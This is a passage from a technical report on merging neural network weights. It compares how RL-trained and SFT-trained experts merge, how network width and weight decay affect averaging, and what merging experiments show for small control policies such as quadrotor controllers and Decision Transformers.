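There is evidence that, in small networks, the barrier arises at least partly because the search fails to find a good match between units. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, trained 50 pairs of networks with two hidden layers to fit straight lines, a task where the output is a continuous number, like a controller's. The average barrier was 0.62 without reordering, 0.32 with weight matching and 0.03 with a gradient-based search that used the training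 data. For cubic curves the figures were 0.58, 0.41 and 0.03. The networks had the same number of weights in each case, so most of the barrier came from a poor match between units.

### Averaging very wide networks without reordering

Reordering may be unnecessary if the networks are wide enough. Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of independently trained classifiers and found that the merged accuracy rose steadily with width. The table shows the accuracy the widest networks lost at the midpoint, in percentage points averaged over three merges.

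| Network | Pictures | Width | Loss without reordering | Loss after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Weight matching gave worse averages in three of the four cases, though the results varied a lot between merges. Shuffling one network's units at random before averaging did little damage. These results differ from the high barriers that Entezari and colleagues found for wide VGG and ResNet models, perhaps because the two groups used different widths and training settings.

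Controllers A and B from the previous section each have two hidden units and output $x$, but averaging their weights gives a controller that outputs 0. Spare units can help. Suppose each controller has four hidden units, with A using only units 1 and 2, B using only units 3 and 4, and all other weights set to zero. Averaging then halves every weight in use, so each pair of units contributes $\tfrac14x$ and the merged controller outputs $\tfrac12x$. Doubling that output gives the correct value without reordering any hidden units.

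Ito and colleagues found something similar in their wide classifiers. In the hidden layers they examined, most units hardly responded to any picture, and the strongly responding units of two networks overlapped less as width increased. Each network's weights also responded weakly to signals from the other's units. When these conditions hold, layer $\ell$ of the average network gives approximately

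$$f_\ell\!\left(x;\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)\approx\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\ell}\big[f_\ell(x;\theta_a)+f_\ell(x;\theta_b)\big].$$

This is what an ensemble of the two networks would compute, apart from the shrinking factor. A classifier's answer is the class with the largest output, so shrinking all the outputs equally doesn't change the answer. Ito and colleagues only had to rescale the outputs to bring the loss barrier close to zero as well.

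The size of a controller's output matters. The Crazyflie controller has three layers of weights, so if the formula applied to it, the average of two controllers would output $\tfrac18(f_a+f_b)$, a quarter of the mean command. Multiplying the output by four would not correct this exactly, because the formula leaves out the biases, which don't shrink at the same rate. *REPAIR* (2022) describes a similar effect in averaged networks, where units in the deeper layers become nearly constant whatever the input.

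Wide networks also needed strong weight decay, a training rule that continually pulls weights towards zero. When Ito and colleagues reduced its strength from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers appeared in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. They attribute this to rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary. Strong weight decay keeps the rank low relative to the width and leaves many units idle. Developers often train RL controllers without weight decay, so just widening a controller might not reproduce these results.

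Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested another explanation, that wide networks tolerate noise better. They averaged a trained ResNet-20 with a random network whose weights were of similar size, and accuracy fell less in wider networks. This comes closer to testing for spare capacity than deleting changes does, because it adds unrelated values to a working network's weights.

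Brown and colleagues also checked whether wider networks learn more similar units. After the best reordering they could find, the correlation between two networks' units stayed nearly constant up to 32 times the standard width, even though the barrier to averaging fell. Without reordering, they saw the improvement only after recalculating the averages stored in the networks' normalization layers. Small controllers often have no such layers, so they would need another way to restore the size of their signals.

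In nearly all of these experiments, both networks had learned the same task, so averaging them had to preserve only one skill. Ainsworth and colleagues made the tasks somewhat different by training each of two networks mainly on a different half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, though each network also saw some examples of every class. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but its accuracy was not higher than both, and an ensemble did better.

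Spare units can't resolve a direct disagreement between tasks. Suppose controller C from the previous section, which should output $|x|$, takes B's place in the four-unit example. After doubling, the merged controller outputs $\tfrac12(x+|x|)$, which has the same error for negative $x$ as the two-unit version.

### Whether small controllers have weights to spare

A network can be small and still have more weights than its task requires. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies to move bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A linear policy multiplies the observation by a single matrix of weights to get the action, and has no hidden units. On standard locomotion tasks, these policies reached rewards comparable to those of neural networks.

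One task is to make a two-legged body called HalfCheetah run. The policy takes in 17 numbers and outputs six, so a linear policy needs 102 weights. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units would have 5,702, about 56 times as many. The Crazyflie controller may be oversized too, since the RAPTOR policy flies a range of quadrotors with fewer than half as many weights.

Linear policies also show that averaging outputs does not require any spare weights. If two of them have weight matrices $W_A$ and $W_B$, their average always outputs the mean of their two actions:

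$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)x=\tfrac12W_Ax+\tfrac12W_Bx .$$

There are no hidden units to reorder and there is no interaction between the changes. However, the mean of two good actions can be a bad action. Suppose a system has two errors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each action is simply added to the corresponding error. Here are two linear policies and the errors that each leaves after one step:

| Policy | Action on $x_1$ | Action on $x_2$ | New errors |
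|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-x_1+4x_2$ | $-x_2$ | $(4x_2,\;0)$ |
| B | $-x_1$ | $4x_1-x_2$ | $(0,\;4x_1)$ |
| Average | $-x_1+2x_2$ | $2x_1-x_2$ | $(2x_2,\;2x_1)$ |

Policy A takes a starting error of (1, 1) to (4, 0) and then to (0, 0). Policy B also removes the error in two steps. Their average takes it to (2, 2), then (4, 4), and the error keeps doubling. The merged policy averages the two policies' outputs exactly, but it makes the system unstable. Classifiers don't have this problem, because one prediction doesn't change the next image. For a controller, a low barrier in the error on recorded actions would not guarantee stable behaviour.

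Studies of RL training give some reason to doubt that small networks have plenty of usable capacity. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called a unit dormant if its average activity was very low compared with the rest of its layer. The share of dormant units grew as networks learned to play Atari games, and resetting those units from time to time improved learning. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) reports a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to fit new targets.

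These findings show that RL can leave part of a network unused and make it harder for further training to use it. They don't show that the networks were too small at the start. Merging doesn't train the idle units, so it might benefit from them, as in the four-unit example, but only if the units idle in one policy are active in the other. Two policies that share their initial weights might instead rely on many of the same units. The dormant-unit experiments also mainly concern networks that estimate future reward, so policy networks may behave differently.

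A developer could practically test the effect of spare units by making the controller wider. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units instead of 64, the Crazyflie controller would have about 1.07 million weights, 192 times as many as before. That is still small by this report's standard, although it may be too large for a palm-sized drone to run. To isolate the effect of width, the developer would need to train controllers of several widths from scratch on the same task, compare the averages with and without reordering, and measure the reward in flight. Results from image classifiers suggest that the barrier could rise before it falls as width increases.

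### Larger RL networks trained from scratch

Recent work has made much larger RL networks trainable. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained policies up to 1,024 layers deep and found that depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the weight vectors at a fixed length during training, and performance kept improving as the networks grew. These results show that extra capacity can help an RL agent learn, but not that it leaves room for a second agent's skills.

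Neither group merged its networks, and no published work appears to have merged policies this large trained from scratch. The image results suggest that how a policy is enlarged would matter. Extra layers raised barriers in the classifiers, so a 1,024-layer policy might be harder to average than a shallow one, despite its size. Weights held to a fixed length would also need a correction, because averaging shortens them. In some of the large RL systems, most of the extra weights are in the critic, a separate network that estimates future reward during training, while the policy that a developer would want to merge remains small.

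## How reinforcement learning changes the weights

The scaling studies mostly merged experts trained on fixed examples. If learning from reward produces weight changes that combine more easily, small controllers could have an advantage that those studies would not have shown. Researchers can test this on language models by training some copies of a base model with SFT and others with RL, then merging each set.

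### Merging RL experts and SFT experts

*Enough is as good as a feast* directly compares merging experts trained by SFT with merging experts trained by GRPO, an RL algorithm in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training makes the better attempts more likely. The researchers trained both sets of experts from Llama 3.1 8B for five tasks, merged the experts in pairs, and averaged each task's score over the merges that included that task's expert.

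| Task | SFT expert | After TIES merge | RL expert | After TIES merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

In the paper, the average drop in score after merging is 7.1% for RL experts and 19% for SFT experts. But the five unmerged SFT scores average 65.1, not 61.5 as reported, which makes the SFT drop 23%. About nine-tenths of the difference between the RL and SFT drops comes from the instruction and puzzle tasks. On ranking, the RL experts lost slightly more than the SFT experts. With plain averaging, the RL puzzle expert lost 56% of its score, close to the SFT puzzle expert's 64%.

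The researchers repeated three of the tasks (mathematics, programming and instructions) with a smaller and a larger base model. The table shows the average drop after merging.

| Base model | SFT, TIES | RL, TIES | SFT, averaging | RL, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 9% | 0% | 6% | 2% |

(The 9% is calculated from the three task scores, because the printed average doesn't match them.) Losses fell as model size increased for both kinds of expert. Under TIES, RL experts from the 3B model lost less than SFT experts from the 24B model, so the training method mattered more than an eightfold increase in size. Under averaging, the 24B SFT experts lost less than the 3B RL experts.

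In these results, one RL recipe merged better than one SFT recipe, but the recipes differed in several ways. The SFT learning rate was five times the RL one, and the RL expert for following instructions trained on different prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, programming and instructions before RL, so that it would succeed often enough to earn useful rewards. If the RL experts all started from that tuned model, they had a better base than the SFT experts, and a better base greatly improved merging in the PaLM-2 study. The RL scores fit this explanation. When merged with TIES, the experts lost at most 2% on the three tasks covered by the earlier fine-tuning, but 24% on puzzles and 5% on ranking, which the fine-tuning didn't cover.

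### How far training moves the weights

RL also moved the weights much less. The researchers measured the length of the task vectors for three tasks:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| SFT on the model's own filtered outputs | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

In the curvature estimate, the harm that one task vector does to another expert grows with the square of the vector's length. The RL vector for mathematics is about an eighth as long as the SFT one, so it would do about a seventieth of the harm if the curvature were the same. The RL expert still scored higher on mathematics, so a short task vector need not mean a weak skill. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and RL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same mathematics data. The SFT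 vector was about 30 times as long as the RL one, yet the two versions averaged 44.1 and 45.5 on six mathematics tests, up from 19.0 for the base model.

*Enough is as good as a feast* argues that direction matters as well. It reports moving each expert's weights towards a merged network, then moving them the same distance in a random direction. The random moves did little harm to either kind of expert. Moving towards the merge harmed the SFT experts but not the RL experts, and the paper attributes this difference to RL updates for different tasks being closer to perpendicular to each other.

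The RL experts were much closer to the merge, though, which could explain their stability without any difference in direction. Moving towards the merge also removes part of the expert's own change, so the other task can't cause all the damage. Still, this move damaged the SFT experts far more than a random move of equal length did. Estimates that treat task vectors as random may therefore overstate how much room a large network has for multiple tasks.

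### Fewer sign conflicts

The same researchers also counted sign conflicts among the largest entries of each task vector, varying the share of entries they kept. RL experts had fewer conflicts than SFT experts at every share, especially among the largest entries. Either the RL experts' large changes agree in sign more often or they fall on different weights, but the curves don't show which.

They also report a lower "conflict norm" for RL. To calculate it, they multiply the two experts' changes at each weight and measure the overall size of the negative products. The norm depends heavily on the length of the task vectors. Shrinking both vectors to a tenth of their length would cut the norm to a hundredth of its value without changing any sign or the cosine.

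Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found that the SFT and RL updates of their one base model disagreed in sign at 44.91% of the weights, slightly less than the half expected for unrelated vectors. When they kept only the largest tenth of each vector, these conflicts fell to 7.1% of the weights remaining in the RL vector. Much of that fall is automatic, because a weight that SFT no longer changes can't be in conflict. Keeping a random tenth of the SFT entries would have lowered the figure further, from 48.33% to about 4.8%.

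Removing conflicts had little effect on the merged model's performance. After a search for the best strength for each task vector, the merge averaged 49.3 with pruning and 49.1 without it. Adding the two complete vectors at full strength scored about 46.9, still better than either original. A standard TIES merge scored only 37.8. However, both originals had learned mathematics, so the merge didn't have to preserve two different skills.

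### Training on the model's own outputs

*Enough is as good as a feast* proposes three reasons why RL experts merge well. The first is that RL trains on outputs from the current model, known as on-policy data, whereas SFT usually trains on text from elsewhere. The vector lengths support this, since replacing outside answers with the model's own correct ones in supervised training cut the length for mathematics from 6.50 to 2.36.

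Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. Forgetting resembles interference because it is the harm that one task vector does to abilities the base model already had. They trained a 3B language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7B robot model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, RL preserved older abilities better than SFT. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so a poor choice of learning rate is less likely to explain the result.

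The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the trained model's probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} .$$

Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over inputs from the new task, so they didn't need data from the old ones. The size and sparsity of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. This may be because the direction of a change matters as well as its length, as in the curvature estimate. For a small task vector $\tau$, a standard approximation of the KL divergence is $\tfrac12\tau^\top F\tau$, where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the outputs respond to each direction of change.

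An example shows why on-policy training tends to keep a model close to its base. Suppose a model is shown an even digit and must answer with any even digit. The base model answers "2" with probability 0.4, "4" with probability 0.1, and odd digits the rest of the time. If training only reweights the model's own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.8 for "2" and 0.2 for "4". SFT on a dataset that labels every even digit "4" would move all the probability to "4".

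Here it is easier to measure the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, because the first version is infinite for a model that never gives a wrong answer. The result is 0.69 for the reweighted answers and 2.30 for the arbitrary label. More generally, if the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the closest policy that always succeeds has a divergence of

$$\log\frac1p .$$

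Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment like this with a small three-layer network. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to label digits as odd or even while measuring how much it forgot about clothing. RL caused less forgetting than SFT with arbitrary labels. SFT with labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less, so reward wasn't necessary to reduce forgetting. The experiment shows that RL's advantage over SFT with arbitrary labels doesn't require a large model, although this network did have relevant pretraining.

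### Do the updates fade as training succeeds?

The second proposed cause is that RL makes smaller updates as the model improves. An RL update depends on the advantage, the difference between the reward $r$ for an output and the average reward for that input. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and the advantage is zero. The researchers prove that

$$\mathbb E|A|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\le\sqrt{(r_{\max}-\mu)(\mu-r_{\min})},$$

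where $\mu$ is the average reward, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The bound falls to zero as $\mu$ approaches the maximum. It also falls to zero as $\mu$ approaches the minimum, so a policy that always fails learns nothing either.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average size of the advantage is $2p(1-p)$. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average size becomes $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

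| Probability of success | Ordinary advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The GRPO updates shrink more slowly, and they may not have shrunk much for the models in the merging experiment. The RL mathematics expert answered 64.6% of test questions correctly. If it had a 64.6% chance on every training question, its GRPO advantages would have an average size of 0.96, close to the maximum. If it always solved some questions and never solved others, the advantages would be zero, but partly because it had stopped learning from the questions it never solved.

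The proof also assumes that SFT updates stay equally strong. But in SFT, the gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token. This gradient also shrinks as the model learns the examples, although varied human text keeps it from reaching zero. If the researchers used Adam, as is usual for language models, small gradients need not produce small steps, because Adam rescales them.

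Even if updates do shrink, the total change may be large, because the weights can move a long way before the policy succeeds consistently. Smaller late updates may help explain why the RL vectors are short, but the proof does not show that they are the main reason.

### Learning from wrong answers

The third proposed cause is that RL learns from failures as well as successes. The researchers tested this by ignoring all attempts with a negative advantage. The resulting experts performed worse on their own tasks (58.5 instead of 64.6 in mathematics, for example) and lost more performance when merged.

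Shenfeld and colleagues reached a different conclusion about forgetting. They compared on-policy and fixed-data methods, each with and without negative examples. The on-policy methods retained more of the older abilities whether or not they used negative examples. Both results could be right, because losing an old ability is different from losing a new skill in a merge. But on-policy data has more support than negative examples as the general explanation.

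### Sparse updates don't mean separate updates

A task vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public language models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They then repeated two RL runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced almost the same weights, with equal or better test scores.

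The researchers attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the model would produce itself. Explicit penalties for moving away from the base model made little difference. Larger models in the same family tended to have sparser updates. In the Tulu 3 models, RL changed 18.6% of the weights at 8B and 4.8% at 70B, though the 70B model still had more changed weights, about 3.4 billion compared with 1.5 billion.

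Some of the sparsity may come from rounding, as it did for Khan and colleagues. These models stored their weights in a 16-bit format, in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Controllers commonly use a more precise 32-bit format, which would preserve smaller changes. Two networks can therefore have different counts of changed weights even if RL moved their weights by similar amounts.

Different experts' sparse updates overlap more than expected by chance, which makes them less useful for merging than they would be if each expert changed different weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

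In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined three public agents that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL. The final column below shows how many of each agent's weight changes would be unique to that agent if RL had changed weights at random in all three.

| Agent | Weights changed | Changes unique to this agent | Unique by chance |
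|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.2% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 44% |
| Long-term memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 52% |

All three agents overlapped more than expected by chance, especially the programming agent. The table shows that RL updates aren't always sparse, since RL changed more than half of the memory agent's weights.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues focused on the weight changes unique to each agent, which averaging three agents shrinks to a third of their size. When they added only one agent's unique changes to the base model, performance improved on that agent's tasks with almost no harm on other tasks. Reducing those changes to a third of their size removed much of the benefit.

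The merging method RAM averages each weight only over the agents that changed it, and keeps changes made by only one agent at full strength. A variant, RAM+, enlarges these unique changes by up to 20% to compensate for what an agent loses where its changes overlap with others. Over 12 tests, the relevant specialists averaged 64.4. Task arithmetic scored 58.3, TIES 60.0, DARE with task arithmetic 63.3, RAM 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. The best strength for RAM+ was chosen using the same tests, so its lead may be somewhat overstated. Even so, the choice of merging method clearly still matters for RL experts.

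The smaller base model in that study, Llama 3.2 3B, was more fragile. Merging three RL agents by TIES lowered one measure of its general instruction following by 11 points, while RAM lowered it by 2.5. With the 7B Qwen model, TIES raised the same measure by 2 points. Yuan, Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model having fewer spare weights, but the models also came from different developers and the agents had different skills.

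### Comparing a merge with joint RL training

Unlike these tests, McClendon's AppWorld experiment compares a merged network with one trained by RL on all the tasks together. It uses one specialist for easier tasks and one for harder tasks. The final test had 168 tasks, including 63 from a still harder group that the models almost never completed. Partial credit is the average share of a task's checks that a model passed.

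| Model | Easier tasks completed | Harder tasks completed | All tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier-task specialist | 31.6% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Harder-task specialist | 29.8% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| Joint RL training | 36.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 35.1% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 0.459 |

The differences in completed tasks were too small to distinguish from chance. For joint training, the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.7% to 21.4%. On the more sensitive partial-credit measure, both merges scored significantly below joint training and the harder-task specialist. McClendon cautions against reading much into this result, because it comes from one training run per model and the ranking changes with the measure.

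There was also little to combine, because the harder-task specialist did almost as well on the easier tasks as the specialist trained on them. A tie between merging and joint training here is weak evidence of how the two would compare for experts with very different skills.

The two specialists' task vectors had a cosine between 0.06 and 0.10, although the sets of weights they changed overlapped by about 65%. McClendon checked whether the low cosine came from LoRA, the fine-tuning method, which adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each fixed weight matrix. Random updates of the same form had cosines below 0.0001, while task vectors from two points in one specialist's training had a cosine of about 0.8. So the specialists had learned something in common, but their task vectors pointed in mostly different directions.

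LoRA also explains why TIES and RAM+ gave similar results. It changes nearly all the weights in the matrices it adapts, so RAM+ finds few unique changes to protect and mostly averages. For TIES, the signs of the overlapping changes agreed 51.9% of the time, almost exactly what the cosine predicts, so choosing a sign does little to identify which change matters. The test could also have missed a small advantage for either method, since the two merges differed on only 22 tasks, of which RAM+ completed 12 and TIES 10.

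The training runs also give a reason to be cautious about assuming that updates fade during training. The task vectors grew about fourfold over nine rounds of RL. After the fifth round, the easier-task specialist's average training reward fell from 0.569 to 0.387. RL did not settle near a good solution, so McClendon had to choose an earlier version to merge.

### RL without a pretrained base

All of these experiments started from pretrained networks. A controller trained from scratch has to change its weights much more, because it must learn useful internal features as well as how to act on them.

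On-policy training keeps each version of the policy close to the one before, but thousands of small updates can still take the policy far from its initial weights. Some control algorithms also learn from stored experience collected by earlier versions of the policy, so their data isn't fully on-policy. A policy that always succeeds must diverge from the initial policy by at least $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the initial policy's success rate. Pretraining lowers this minimum by raising $p$. It is only 0.69 for a base model that already succeeds half the time, but 13.8 for a random controller that succeeds once in a million attempts.

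Updates that fade once a controller succeeds reliably provide even less protection, because a controller trained from scratch makes most of its changes before then. If it gets no reward at first, its advantage can also be near zero early in training, because every attempt fails. The Crazyflie controller avoids that problem because it earns partial rewards even when it flies badly. But its rewards still vary with its starting position and its random exploratory actions, so they may not become constant even when it flies well.

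A network can learn from failures without pretraining, but the process may work differently. When training makes a language model less likely to give a wrong answer, much of the probability can move to other answers that were already fairly likely under the base model. A randomly initialized controller has no learned distribution like this, so finding that one motor command made the drone tip over does not identify which of the many other commands would keep it level.

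The sparse updates may not appear in controllers either. Mukherjee and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and a network that must build all its features probably needs to change most of its weights.

Merging also has a different effect when the base is untrained, because averaging two experts with the same starting weights moves each of them halfway back towards those weights. Random starting weights give a controller that cannot fly, whereas a pretrained base is a network that already works.

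Shenfeld and colleagues' results with a small network trained on digits suggest that RL could still help controllers if they were pretrained first. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a broadly trained quadrotor policy, such as RAPTOR's, into two sets of experts, one by RL and one by imitation. A third set, trained by RL from shared random weights, would show whether any advantage came from the reward or from the pretrained base.

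## Merging tests on small control networks

A few experiments have merged control policies directly. The policies were trained in different ways, which limits how far each result applies to controllers trained by RL. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In offline RL, it learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. In live RL, it learns by trial and error, as the Crazyflie controller did.

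The closest test is *Merging Decision Transformers* (Lawson and Qureshi), which combined policies that make simulated bodies run, hop and walk. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) merged policies for robot arms trained on different recordings. *Renaissance Robot* (Tan, Senanayake and Ramos) fused pairs of policies to use as a starting point for learning a new task. *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) trained two policies together so that every weighted average of the two would work.

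| Experiment | How the policies learned | How they started | Training after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformers | Offline data | From random weights, a language model, or a policy trained on all the tasks | Part of the network, in most tests |
| Robot fleet | Imitation, plus one live RL test | In separate training runs | None in some tests, repeated rounds in others |
| Optimal-transport fusion | Live RL | In separate training runs | The whole network, on a new task |
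| Subspace of policies | Live RL | Together, as two ends of one line | None |

### What control adds

Robots with different bodies have different sensors and motors. Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, has 11 observations and three motors. Walker and HalfCheetah are both two-legged and have 17 observations and six motors, but the numbers refer to different joints. Lawson and Qureshi therefore gave each robot its own input and output layers and merged only the layers in between. In a network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and six outputs, the layers in between contain 73% of the weights.

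Separate input layers also make the middle layers harder to match. If two policies receive the same observations, we can pair units that respond to forward speed in both. If each robot's input layer learned separately, its first output might represent speed for one robot and a knee angle for the other. Averaging the next layer's weights then mixes unrelated quantities. A shared pretrained network reduces this problem because each input layer learns to supply signals that the same middle layers can already use.

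The other difficulty is that small errors can compound, as they did with the two linear policies whose average was unstable. Suppose a position error $x$ grows by 10% per step when left alone, and the trained policy's command removes 20% of it. If a merged policy outputs only a share $s$ of that command, the error follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1.1-0.2s)\,x_t .$$

Starting from an error of 1:

| Share of the correct command | Error after 1 step | Error after 100 steps |
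|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.00003 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 1.02 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 132 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 13,781 |

After one step, the 60% and 40% policies are only 0.04 apart. After 100 steps, the 60% policy has removed most of the error, while under the 40% policy the error has grown sevenfold. The 25% row matches the formula for very wide networks, which gives a quarter-strength command when two three-layer controllers are averaged.

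Feedback can also rescue a poor merge. The 60% policy's commands are far too weak, yet it still brings the system under control because it keeps correcting whatever error remains. A merged policy's error on recorded actions can therefore make it look either safer or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues define a performance barrier that avoids this problem by measuring the task itself:

$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\;\tfrac12\big(T(\theta)+T(\theta')\big)-T\big((1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda\theta'\big),$$

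where $T$ is the reward or success rate that a policy achieves when it runs.

### Averaging Decision Transformers

A Decision Transformer treats control as sequence prediction. It takes recent observations and actions, along with the total reward still wanted at each step, and predicts the next action. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, so the method resembles imitation learning more than online RL. Users can request good performance by setting the wanted reward high, even though the policy learned from both good and bad recordings.

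Lawson and Qureshi trained one such policy for each robot from random weights. Each policy had three transformer layers with 596,000 weights in total, not counting its input and output layers. Attention layers combine information from different points in the sequence. Averaging one of them with the same layer from another robot's policy did little damage, and even replacing it outright did little or no damage. The other main layers, which process each point separately, were more sensitive.

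Averaging more layers of the HalfCheetah and Hopper policies lowered the reward further, and averaging the whole transformer brought it close to zero. A merge that works for each layer alone may therefore fail when applied to all of them.

The attention layers were a partial exception, since the HalfCheetah and Walker policies could exchange all their attention weights without losing any reward. To find out why, Lawson and Qureshi removed attention from the trained policies. In the table, a score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random and 100 matches an expert. The "medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy.

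| Robot | Expert recordings | Medium recordings | Medium and expert recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 89.9 → 90.1 | 40.4 → 40.8 | 88.6 → 41.5 |
| Walker | 109.4 → 109.8 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 109.4 → 86.9 |
| Hopper | 108.8 → 68.8 | 76.4 → 52.2 | 108.3 → 74.1 |

The swaps used policies trained on expert recordings. On those recordings, HalfCheetah and Walker barely needed attention, so replacing their attention weights with another robot's could hardly hurt them. Hopper did rely on attention, and averaging its attention weights with HalfCheetah's cut its reward by 21%. The success of the swaps is therefore weak evidence that the robots had learned compatible skills.

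### Retraining part of the network after merging

Averaging the whole transformer failed, so Lawson and Qureshi averaged only some of the layers, froze the result, and retrained the remaining weights separately for each robot on its own recordings. This still produces a mostly shared network, but it requires data and training that an ordinary merge doesn't.

With the HalfCheetah and Hopper transformers fully averaged and frozen, retraining only the input and output layers restored 86% of HalfCheetah's original reward and 61% of Hopper's. Also retraining the normalization layers, which make up 0.26% of the transformer's size, raised these figures to 98% and 90%. Averaged image classifiers also improved when researchers corrected the size of their internal signals, so wrongly sized signals may have caused part of the original failure in the control transformers.

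Averaging did help, since both tasks did better with the averaged transformer than with the other task's transformer. HalfCheetah reached only 3% of its original reward with Hopper's frozen transformer and its own retrained input and output layers. Hopper reached 48% in the reverse setup. Testing a frozen transformer with random weights would also have been useful, because it would have shown how much the retrained layers can achieve alone.

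Lawson and Qureshi then merged all three robots' policies from several starting points, again retraining the input, output and normalization layers for each robot.

| Starting point | Transformer weights | Medium recordings | Medium and expert recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 596,000 | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Small language model | 596,000 | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| Small language model, kept near its original weights | 596,000 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
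| GPT-2, kept near its original weights | 84 million | not tested | 92.4 |
| The same GPT-2 policies, merged with Fisher weighting | 84 million | not tested | 95.0 |
| One small network trained on all three tasks | 596,000 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Separate policies | | 61.4 | 99.7 |

The small language model was trained on Wikipedia articles, so it provided a common starting point but no knowledge of running or hopping. Starting from it still raised the merged score on the combined recordings from 55.6 to 66.2. Adding a penalty for moving away from the language model's weights raised it to 69.8. These results agree with evidence from image and language models that a shared base and short task vectors help merging.

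On the medium recordings, however, random starts did about as well as any other. Policies merged from random starts scored 58.0, which is 2.2 points below the best language start and almost the same as joint training. Each merged score averages just two repetitions. The benefit of a shared start seems to depend on the data, and retraining can hide much of the damage from merging when the task is easy.

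GPT-2 gave by far the best merged policies, but it has about 140 times as many transformer weights as the small language model and was trained on far more text. Lawson and Qureshi did not test a network of GPT-2's size trained from random weights, so we can't tell which difference accounts for the jump from 69.8 to 92.4. GPT-2's layers are also wider, which leaves more input and output weights to retrain.

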